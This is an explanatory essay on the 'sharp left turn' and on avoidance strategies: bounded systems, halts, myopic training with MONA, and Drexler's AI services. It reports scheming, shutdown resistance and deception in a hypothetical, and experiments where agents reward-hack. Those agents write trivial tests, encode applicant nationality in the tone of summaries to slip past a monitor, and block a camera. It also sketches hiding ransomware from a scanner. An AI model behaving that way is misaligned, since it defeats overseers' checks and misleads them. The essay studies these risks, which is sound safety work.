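# Avoiding the Sharp Left Turn: Limited AI Systems and Development Halts

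## What is the sharp left turn, and what would avoiding it mean?

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in AI development, in which a system's abilities spread to many new domains while the training that made it safe stops working. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, described it in 2022 as one of the central technical obstacles to building advanced AI safely. Most plans for safe AI are meant to keep a system well behaved through the transition. A smaller group of plans is meant to avoid the transition altogether. Developers would keep their systems below the level at which it becomes possible, or would stop building more capable ones.

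### How training works

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called parameters that together turn an input (such as a passage of text) into an output (such as the next word). The parameters start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them, rather than a person setting them by hand. The developers choose a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the one they wanted. At each step, the network processes some examples, and a computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it. One step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training a large model means repeating this step many times.

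Language models first learn to predict text in this way. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score highly, such as a program that runs correctly or a reply that human raters prefer. Developers control the data and the score, but they do not choose the internal procedure the network learns for scoring well, and they mostly cannot read it off the parameters afterwards. A chatbot that gives honest answers in training may have come to value honesty, or it may have come to value the approval of raters who like honest answers. Its scores would be the same in either case.

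The sharp left turn is a prediction that an AI system's capabilities will generalise to situations that differ from its training data, but its alignment will not. Capabilities are what the system can do. Alignment means that it pursues what its developers intend, including in situations outside its training. Generalising means still performing well, or still behaving as intended, in those situations.

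The danger mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose sequences of actions to bring about an outcome. An agent may also have situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is a model and how people train, test and use it. If such an agent also has aims of its own, it could scheme, which means behaving well while observed so that it can pursue those aims later. Ordinary tests would fail to detect scheming because the agent would deliberately behave well during them.

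### Soares's argument

Soares expects that some developer will eventually train a system that generalises far enough from its training data to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that such a system could threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would not need specific training in its most dangerous skills, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

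Soares argues that skill in one area spreads to others because very different kinds of training reward the same ways of thinking. Forming accurate beliefs, for example, helps with both video games and chemistry problems. These habits rest on a simple logical structure, which he compares to arithmetic, where the same few rules cover every case of people pooling their apples. He describes good reasoning as an "attractor well", meaning that learning systems reach it from many starting points, and he thinks this is how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight.

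The basin does not determine what a system uses its reasoning for, because accurate beliefs and good plans serve almost any aim. Nothing comparable draws the system's aims towards those of its developers, so its aims stay wherever training happened to leave them.

General skill also works against the restraints that developers have trained into an agent. An agent can better achieve nearly any goal if it keeps running, so a capable one has a motive to avoid shutdown. Researchers call such motives instrumental. Most goals give the agent no similar reason to keep a trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares expects it to lose that habit, much as people stop making their old arithmetic mistakes once they have learned the rules.

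He illustrates this with an imaginary developer called OpenMind, which trains its systems in many games and simulated worlds and finds that they readily adopt objectives the staff describe in English. It trains them to let characters designated as operators remove them from a game. It trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they learn to keep their side effects small. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, which they learn to answer as well as any other kind of question. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over easily to new domains because it teaches accurate thinking. The lesson about shutdown does not carry over, and the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive the staff where deception helps.

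Soares uses human evolution as a real example. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and its relatives. Apes had no understanding of fitness. They ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their surroundings both habits promoted fitness. Humans do understand fitness, but they did not switch to pursuing it, and instead kept enjoying good food and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

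None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself. Humans cannot rewire their own brains, yet they have become far more capable than other animals. Soares is also not reassured by language models that answer moral questions well. He observes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but argues that this is no reason to think a smarter chimpanzee would give up its hunger drive after learning about genetic fitness.

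He concedes that this last position is awkward, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt the argument now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he cannot say beforehand which thresholds. Because there are so few early tests of the prediction, the case for it has to rest largely on how strong the proposed mechanism is.

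*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, explains that mechanism in more detail and relies less on evolution. Suppose that flawed training data give a model a hunch that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always starts with a 2. If the model later relies on this hunch while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, the results will be wrong, and the model will have a strong reason to find the error. Now suppose instead that raters rewarded flattery along with kindness, and the model came to value making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any simulation fail, and whether the model keeps it depends on its other desires, which came from the same flawed training. Similarly, a student whose adrenaline spikes in a maths exam tries to calm down because the adrenaline interferes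 with something the student wants, but few people feel any need to correct their use of contraception, even though evolution selected for reproduction.

Training also improves a model's capabilities more reliably than its values. If engineers meant to train a model on weather data but used the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still become more knowledgeable. A mistake in training its values would leave it with the wrong ones. Even values training that goes to plan may favour the wrong model, because one that sincerely cared about honesty would pass up chances to score higher by flattering the raters.

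On this account, small mismatches between a system's aims and the intended ones become permanent when supervision ends or the system finds a way around it. Until then, people can repair flaws in the system's aims. Plans to avoid the turn are meant to keep such correction possible.

### Three claims, and what each strategy does about them

The argument makes three separate claims. The first is that capabilities will generalise far, so that some system performs well in many domains nobody trained it for. The second is that alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems will fail as this happens. The third is that humans will be unable to intervene, either because the change is too fast for them to notice or because they notice but cannot repair the alignment in time. Stronger versions of the first claim add that all abilities rise together, or that they rise in one abrupt jump. These additions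 make the threat worse, but the argument does not depend on them.

Plans for surviving the transition assume that alignment techniques won't necessarily fail. In one plan, developers search for a model with good aims before the turn, then let the model protect those aims itself. An agent generally has reason to preserve its aims, since a future version with different ones would stop working for what it wants now. The model must acquire good aims before it acquires situational awareness, because a model that understands its position while it still has bad aims has a motive to scheme. If all goes well, the model manages its own transition or declines to go through it. But developers may be unable to tell whether they have found such a model, and the model may not be able to reflect on its aims until the turn itself. Even if it preserves its aims exactly, they could turn out, once it has many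 more options, never to have been quite what its developers wanted.

Limited systems are meant to prevent the far-reaching generalisation altogether. Developers deliberately hold such a system below the level at which it could escape correction. They might train it not to plan ahead, confine it to one domain, restrict what it sees and says, or give it only a single decisive task. Soares's view is a reason to doubt some of these methods, since he expects that a developer who pushes hard enough for skill will get general skill. Even if the approach succeeds, it keeps capabilities from generalising only in the systems of developers who adopt it, and another company's agent may still take the sharp left turn.

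A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, by one developer or many, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. It is an answer to the claim that humans cannot intervene, because people would step in before they have built anything that can resist them.

### The usefulness level and the danger level

A limited system is worth building only if it can do something that matters. Two levels of capability decide whether it can. The usefulness level, U, is the capability that a given task requires. The danger level, D, is the capability at which a misaligned system could escape human correction. A system of capability c can do the task and remain correctable, even if its aims are bad, only when

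U ≤ c < D.

Such a value of c exists only if U lies below D.

The usefulness level depends on the task. Sorting invoices takes little ability, but working out how to align a much more capable successor may take a great deal. Sceptics doubt that any system could be clever enough for that and still too weak to rebel. They add that even if such a system were possible, competing developers would quickly move on to more capable ones. The danger level depends on the system's surroundings. A model on an isolated computer would have to be more capable to escape than one that already administers the company's network. Developers can therefore make the inequality easier to satisfy by choosing easier tasks or tightening security.

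Real systems are better at some things than others, so a single number for capability is a simplification. *Bounded AI might be viable* states the condition in several dimensions: the system should be capable enough in the ways people want to use, and weak enough in the abilities that, combined with the useful ones, would let it pursue its aims despite any attempt to interrupt it. For example, a program might design molecules better than any chemist but have no knowledge of people or computer networks. The developer has to judge abilities in combination, because skill at chemistry and skill at persuasion may each be tolerable alone but dangerous in the same system.

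In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a related problem from the developer's side. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. It needs to keep the frontier within the range. Developers can widen the range by learning to control a system's motives, by limiting its options, or by strengthening the outside world against attack. They also need to evaluate risk, to find out where the frontier and the limit of the range are, and to hold back when a further advance would exceed that limit. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight to find it with, and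 they must be willing to wait while the slime melts.

The edge of the safety range and the danger level are closely related, but they can differ. A developer who knew how to align very capable systems reliably could safely build one above the danger level. Without that knowledge, the danger level is the practical limit. Carlsmith also stresses that there are many developers, each with its own frontier and safety range, and that fear of a rival's advantage pushes each of them to take greater risks.

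In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines a loss of control as AI systems that defy their designers and users becoming the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. "Victory" means avoiding this while gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly all intellectual work. "Costly non-failure" means avoiding it but giving up some of those benefits. He wants victory, but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

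In Carlsmith's terms, people avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. This can still lead to victory, rather than costly non-failure, if they get the benefits another way. He mentions AI systems that are not agents, agents with a narrow range of skills or only short-term aims, fast systems only somewhat better than humans, and humans with enhanced minds. These alternatives may be slower or more expensive. How much that matters depends on the benefit, since extra intelligence helps less where the speed of experiments and construction limits progress.

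A harder problem is how long avoidance can last. When Carlsmith wrote in early 2025, the world was avoiding the alignment problem by his definition only because nobody had yet built a superintelligent agent, but the threat remained. The benefits people forgo by holding back may include help in making AI safe. He therefore treats a halt as a waystation from which people still need a path to somewhere better. As he understands it, MIRI's leadership favours a global pause first and enhanced human researchers after that.

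### The dispute over whether it will happen

Critics have mostly challenged the comparison with evolution. They argue that natural selection wasted nearly everything animals learned, because each brain learned quickly during its lifetime, but death erased the results and only a slight change in genes reached the next generation. A deliberately cautious estimate is that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If human culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances around 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The critics attribute the rapid growth of human ability to people beginning to pass on knowledge that would otherwise have been lost. AI developers can't make a comparable gain, since they already put most of their computing power into single large training runs and keep the result.

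The critics also deny that humans show what happens when a trained system enters a new environment. Each person's brain learns from scratch in the environment where they live, so ancient and modern humans resemble two separate training runs rather than one trained system that was moved. The critics accept that progress could be rapid, for instance once AI systems take over AI research. But they expect alignment techniques to survive that mostly intact, just as they think the techniques have survived the improvements that human researchers made.

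These objections considerably weaken the forecast of a sudden leap, but they weaken the claim about aims less, because neither the attractor well nor the logarithm example relies on natural history.

Beren (2024) disputes the claim about aims in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, arguing mainly that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof, for example, takes far less work than finding one. The reward models that developers use in training, which predict how a human would rate an output, work well even though they are often small additions to a much larger network. A cautious system can usually do fine by treating any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but no such simple rule helps an agent that has to act effectively in an uncertain world. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. And because people write about values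 constantly, a language model learns them along with everything else.

Beren cautions that a powerful system optimising directly against a reward model may find the model's flaws, and he does not claim to fully understand how developers could instil values in every kind of agent. These caveats matter because Soares predicts that AI systems will understand human values and not care about them. Beren calls it increasingly unlikely that AI systems will fail to understand human values as they grow more capable, but Soares never predicted that failure. A good judge of outcomes would address Soares's concern only if the agent's choices followed the judge's verdict.

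Defenders of the sharp left turn idea have restated it in a way that concedes a good deal to critics. They imagine a designer who built the human brain 100,000 years ago, gave it sensible drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tested it in the Africa of that time, and left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. The drives still work as she built them, but people have kept learning and used their knowledge to make a world her tests never covered. The essential ability in this version is to generate ideas, tell which ones make sense, and keep building on those. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. In 2025, the defenders argued that publicly available AI models had little of this ability on their own because they could not revise their permanent knowledge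 as they worked. In their account, the sharp left turn happens when AI systems acquire this ability.

Under this restatement, the good behaviour of existing models is weak evidence about how later ones will behave. The restatement also shares a problem with the original, which is that evidence from present systems cannot refute it or do much to confirm it. Its proponents lean towards pessimism but say they are unsure.

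Some people who work on AI safety have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI systems under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer maintains, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

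### If the rise is gradual

Even if the critics are right that capability grows in small steps, slow growth would reach a dangerous level as surely as fast growth. Whether that ends badly depends on whether alignment holds at that level, that is, on what the systems aim to do.

A slow rise in capability helps the plans for surviving the transition, since developers can test each model and fix the problems they find before training the next. It also helps avoidance, possibly more. If capability rose in a single step by more than the distance between U and D, a developer could go from a system too weak for the task to one too strong to correct, with no chance to stop in between. If every step is smaller than that distance, some system will land in the gap. The developer must still recognise that system and allow for ways its capability could rise after training.

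Gradual progress makes it hard to stop, because no particular step looks like the one to refuse. Each model differs little from its predecessor, the predecessor behaved well, and a company that stops loses ground to its rivals. Some people who expect a sharp left turn think it is more likely to take a couple of years than a single training run, and they expect people to waste that time.

There would be no case for avoidance if alignment reliably kept up with capability past the danger level, because developers who held back would give up large benefits for nothing. But all the reassuring evidence so far comes from systems that people could still correct and retrain after a failure. Above the danger level, they may not get a second attempt. Dalrymple's new estimate justifies a smaller sacrifice than his old one did, but a 5% chance of extinction would still justify a very large one.

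## Can training keep a system from planning ahead?

An agent that cared only about its present step would have little reason to scheme, gather money or influence, or resist shutdown, however well it understood these strategies. Scheming benefits an agent only later, once people have stopped watching, and money and influence are useful only after the work of gathering them. Resisting shutdown is pointless for an agent that wants nothing after its present step.

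Myopic training aims to produce agents that don't plan ahead by rewarding each step on its own, never for what later steps achieve. But most valuable work takes many steps, and the early ones often prove useful only at the end. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called MONA, in which an overseer supplies the foresight that the training leaves out. Earlier work had shown that short-sightedness is easy to produce in simple cases but can easily be lost.

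### Early work on short-sighted learners

*Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019) argues that much of machine learning is short-sighted by default. Suppose a model answers a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer to the first would change the world so that the second became very easy. Gradient descent credits success on the second question to the parts of the network that produced the second answer. The parts that made the question easy get no credit and are penalized for the worse first answer. Other parts can benefit from the easy question without that penalty, so the manipulative habit tends to disappear.

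Reinforcement learning can strengthen a system's habit of planning ahead because it tracks how earlier actions contributed to later scores. People want a predictor to be short-sighted, fitting its beliefs to the world without trying to change the world. But Demski allowed that a network might come to contain a planner with its own aims, which could give short-sighted answers throughout training while caring about more distant results.

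In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that short-sightedness can disappear when developers change something that seems unrelated to it. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving some of them away. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A short-sighted recommender does not account for how its choices change its users, so the incentive to change them stays hidden.

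Researchers tested when training leads an agent to plan ahead by having it play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point on the current step and raises it by one point on the next. The training counted only the current reward, so the agent should always have defected, and agents trained with a plain learning algorithm did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but agents in large populations often cooperated. The outer loop compares learners after they have had time to benefit from their earlier choices, so it selects for far-sighted ones.

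Training also produced foresighted behavior without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time even though it was set to ignore all future reward. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and the algorithm credited that reward to the current action instead of the earlier one.

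Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment went to another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain algorithm, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent copying. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted its users' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. A developer who repeatedly copies the best-performing version of a system is running this kind of loop, though a toy simulation is weak evidence about large models.

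### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters its raters does this in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an agent disables a check and then exploits its absence.

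Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. That stops working once agents find strategies that people can't follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. In an open-ended task, a baffling, high-scoring strategy may be brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

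Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the way of acting that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and r is the reward for that step. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Because the sum runs to the end of the task, an early action gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible, including those from an exploit many steps later.

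Myopic training sets γ to zero, which leaves only the first term:

r(sₜ, aₜ)

An agent trained in this way learns nothing from a later payoff, whether honest or dishonest. MONA adds a second term:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's outcome. Filan (2025), who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner, describes the method as optimising each action against a human's sense of whether such actions are generally good. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

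Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a causal path from its action to its reward. In ordinary training, every later situation and reward lies on such a path. Under MONA, only the present situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval do. So the agent gains nothing by preparing an exploit for later, but it still gains by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking now.

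The MONA paper proves two results about how well a MONA agent can perform. If the approval equals the reward a perfect agent could expect from that point on, MONA finds the best possible way of acting. If it equals the reward a given expert could expect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The method can therefore do better than imitation, which at most reproduces the expert.

### A worked example

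Suppose an agent can take one of three steps. None of them earns an immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

| Step | What it does | Reward that follows later | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sets up an exploit that nobody will detect | 10 | 1 |
| B | Makes honest, visible progress | 6 | 6 |
| C | Makes honest progress in a way the overseer cannot follow | 9 | 2 |

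Between A and B, training on final outcomes compares 10 with 6 and reinforces A. Nobody corrects this because nobody detects the exploit. MONA compares the forecasts, 1 and 6, and reinforces B. It does so even though the overseer hasn't recognised A as an exploit, because A doesn't look useful.

When C is added, MONA still picks B. C's 9 points are real, but the overseer forecasts only 2, so MONA gives up 3 points of real value. It rejects both A and C because the overseer sees little use in either. The protection against A also depends on the overseer's forecast staying low. If an agent could describe A persuasively enough to raise that forecast to 7, the agent would get that reward immediately, and MONA would reinforce A.

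### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings, each with a built-in exploit. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards, to isolate the effect of crediting actions for rewards received at later steps.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which a second model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program and earned a reward equal to the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Since the model could already solve such problems, they instructed it to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance. They acknowledge that this instruction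 may have affected its learning in subtle ways.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

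In the second setting, the same model judged invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

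Over five runs, the MONA agents reached roughly that limit and the ordinary agents exceeded it. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 for both, on a scale that ran to 1. The ordinary agents were passing nationality along through the tone of the summary. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, one summary of the Welsh version praised a low ratio of debt to income, while the summary of an otherwise identical English version warned of very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not.

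It is less clear that the monitor is why the ordinary agents learned to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment does show that ordinary training can teach a model to send itself a coded message that a monitor misses.

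The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, which earns 1 point, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per move. The approval came from a computed solution to the intended task, with varying amounts of random noise added to represent an imperfect overseer.

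Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon lengthened. Noisier approval made the one-step agent worse at the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating. When the exploit required more boxes, and so more moves, longer horizons remained safe. The researchers also started from an agent that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop about as quickly as it trained a new agent to do the task without cheating.

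A fourth setting produced no useful comparison because ordinary training led to no lasting exploit for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, just as they did under MONA.

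The three successful tests support the account of incentives, but they provide little evidence about whether people can provide good enough approval. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers took the approval from a solution they already had. The language-model tasks had only two steps and an exploit the researchers understood in advance.

### Where the approval comes from

The overseer's forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and the natural way to improve them is to observe what happens, but this can bring the exploit back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that they did not train further, and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy, and nationality influenced the decisions again, even though the training was still myopic.

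They reply that approval should depend on whether a step seems good and never on its observed results. They rank the ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. This restricts the agent severely, so they expect it will often be better to ask whether the step would help if the agent continued. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice nationality encoded in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and scores what happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

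Much current practice is closer to that end. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, covers systems that score individual steps but adjust the scores with hindsight or combine them with the results of running test cases. These systems resemble MONA because they reward each step, but their rewards also depend on outcomes.

Outcomes could also affect rewards through the overseer's experience. An overseer who sees step A earn 10 points in one round of training may forecast 10 points for it in the next, which would reward the exploit one round late. Developers could hide these results from overseers, but the overseers would then learn more slowly which steps are useful.

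One follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), has begun to test learned approval. Using the published code, it reproduces the original result, in which agents learn to cheat under ordinary training but not under MONA. It then replaces the ready-made approval with learned versions, none of which yet makes the agent as capable. Since a real overseer's approval would also have to be learned or estimated, the original results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, although a small grid world can't show by how much.

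### Short-sighted training and far-sighted aims

MONA changes what an agent is rewarded for, which may differ from the goals it learns. Models trained to predict one word at a time write coherent paragraphs, so myopic training does not rule out behaviour that spans many steps. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model that acquired a settled character in earlier training might pursue exploits that reinforcement learning never encouraged.

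*Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay by Evan Hubinger and a colleague, argues that even an agent that truly cares only about the present might act as if it planned ahead. The essay describes a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes 10 points from it in the next. A myopic agent should press the button. An agent that holds back is giving up reward now for more reward later, as a schemer does.

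But suppose the agent knows its earlier selves reasoned exactly as it does, and so probably made the same choice it is making now. If it presses, then, it has probably already lost 10 points. Holding back therefore looks 9 points better, even though the agent cares only about its own episode. The Q-learning agent in Krueger and colleagues' experiment showed a crude version of this pattern without any reasoning.

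An agent may also be unsure where in time it is. If pressing the button gives an agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step won't press it, because the expected loss exceeds the gain. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively in training because it might already be deployed.

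Myopia also does not determine what an agent wants. An agent could care only about the present step and want not to press buttons. For any series of actions, there is some myopic goal that would produce it.

Hubinger and his co-author suggest building agents that reason in deliberately limited ways. Such an agent would always betray copies of itself, never doubt which step it was on, and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its action causes, meets several of these conditions. But an agent that follows it would often gain by rewriting itself to follow another theory. Hubinger and his co-author are less worried that an agent will develop the short-sighted goal of doing well in training, because they see no series of small improvements that leads to it.

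Defenders of myopia also point out that people already know how to build myopic optimisers, at least weak ones, but not ones that reliably obey humans. This is a fair reason to prefer myopia as a target, but it does not show that a given language model is myopic, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who plan ahead. The experiment in which MONA retrained a habitual cheater offers limited reassurance. Training could correct that agent because it cheated openly, whereas a schemer would behave well and leave nothing to correct. Myopic training therefore seems better at not creating far-sighted aims than at removing those a model already has.

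Even without such aims, an agent may find an exploit by accident. The first step of a long exploit might look good in the short term, and later steps might then complete it. Farquhar and colleagues say they therefore cannot prove that myopia rules out any particular class of reward hacking. They consider accidental discovery much less dangerous than deliberate search, which is plausible because exploits that need many coordinated steps are hard to find by chance.

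### The price of an overseer's foresight

Most developers want steps like C, and training on final outcomes produces them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, and that the method would probably never have produced Move 37. They advise against using it on current systems and recommend better monitoring instead. A company that accepted lower reward while its rivals did not would sell a weaker product. The loss would be greatest in work such as mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer and outcomes are a reliable guide.

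When measured outcomes don't reliably reflect quality, some of the ordinary agent's advantage over the MONA agent isn't real. In the programming task, the ordinary agent scored higher but wrote worse programs. Beren's point that judging is easier than doing also applies to overseers, who can recognise a useful step even if they couldn't have invented the plan. But these points help only if the developer knows that the reward is flawed, and a successful exploit makes the reward look fine.

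Developers could also use MONA selectively, accepting a weaker agent when they cannot tolerate even a few disguised failures. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money through a computer and discovers ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scanner on outgoing code catches it. If the developer then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agent against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward, because an overseer has no reason to think compressed code is more useful.

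A compromise is to train on rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on approval after that. In the worked example, this would help if C's reward came sooner than A's, because training with a horizon between the two would reward C but not A. If A's reward came first, any horizon long enough to include C's would include A's as well. Developers would not know which case they were in, since they would not know the exploit existed.

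Other ways of suppressing reward hacking have a similar drawback. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that constrains the directions in which training can change a model. Tighter constraints suppress hacking more but can also hold back learning. The paper leaves tasks with many turns to future work, and says hacking may be more pronounced in them because a model can reach the reward through intermediate actions.

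MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as a program that only lists the expected answers to its tests. Each step must therefore be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent cannot do serious harm within it. More capable agents need shorter steps. Physical isolation could limit what the agent can affect in a single step, as in the boxed myopic agent that Cohen and colleagues have proposed.

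The overseer also depends on the agent for much of the information they need. Hubinger's essay gives the example of an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the draft may be persuaded by it and approve. Without reading it, the overseer can't judge what effect the novel would have. If they then reject anything unclear, the agent can take only steps with obvious and immediate benefits.

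Some sceptics conclude that MONA moves the hard part of the problem to the overseer. An AI overseer with enough foresight to guide a very ambitious project would itself need to be aligned, and human overseers may not have enough foresight. This matters less for less ambitious work, because people can supervise much that they could not do quickly or cheaply themselves. How much alignment research a myopic system could do depends on how much of it consists of steps like B, whose value a human expert can see in advance.

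## Can a capable system be kept narrow?

Myopic training limits how far ahead an agent looks, but developers could instead limit what a system is good at. A narrow system, competent in one domain and incompetent in most others, could far outperform any human at its task and still lack the skills to escape correction.

But much of the work people want from AI crosses domains, and the most successful training methods produce general models. Anyone who proposes to keep AI narrow has to explain how narrow systems could do that work and how developers would build them.

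### Dividing the work among services

Eric Drexler has made the most detailed proposal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI systems provide services, each performing a bounded task. Together, these services could eventually do almost everything people want done, including developing new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translator turns one text into another and is then finished. To do this superbly, it might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would not need a plan for the future of the world. If training rewards both quality and low computation, it discourages the system from using computation on anything except the text. Such a translator would have very broad knowledge, but Drexler expects its bounded task to keep it safe.

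He also separates developing a system from using it. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need the ability to redesign themselves, because they can send their experience to a central developer, who trains a better version and tests it before installing it in the cars.

Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others would suggest designs, build and test the scheduler, monitor it in use, and collect complaints for the next version. The same services could produce a translator the following week, although none of them could do both jobs. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could gradually automate it, and progress could accelerate without any system rewriting itself.

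Drexler argues that a collection of services need not behave like a single agent, since its parts can compete with and criticise each other. He doesn't claim that such a collection would be harmless, because services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

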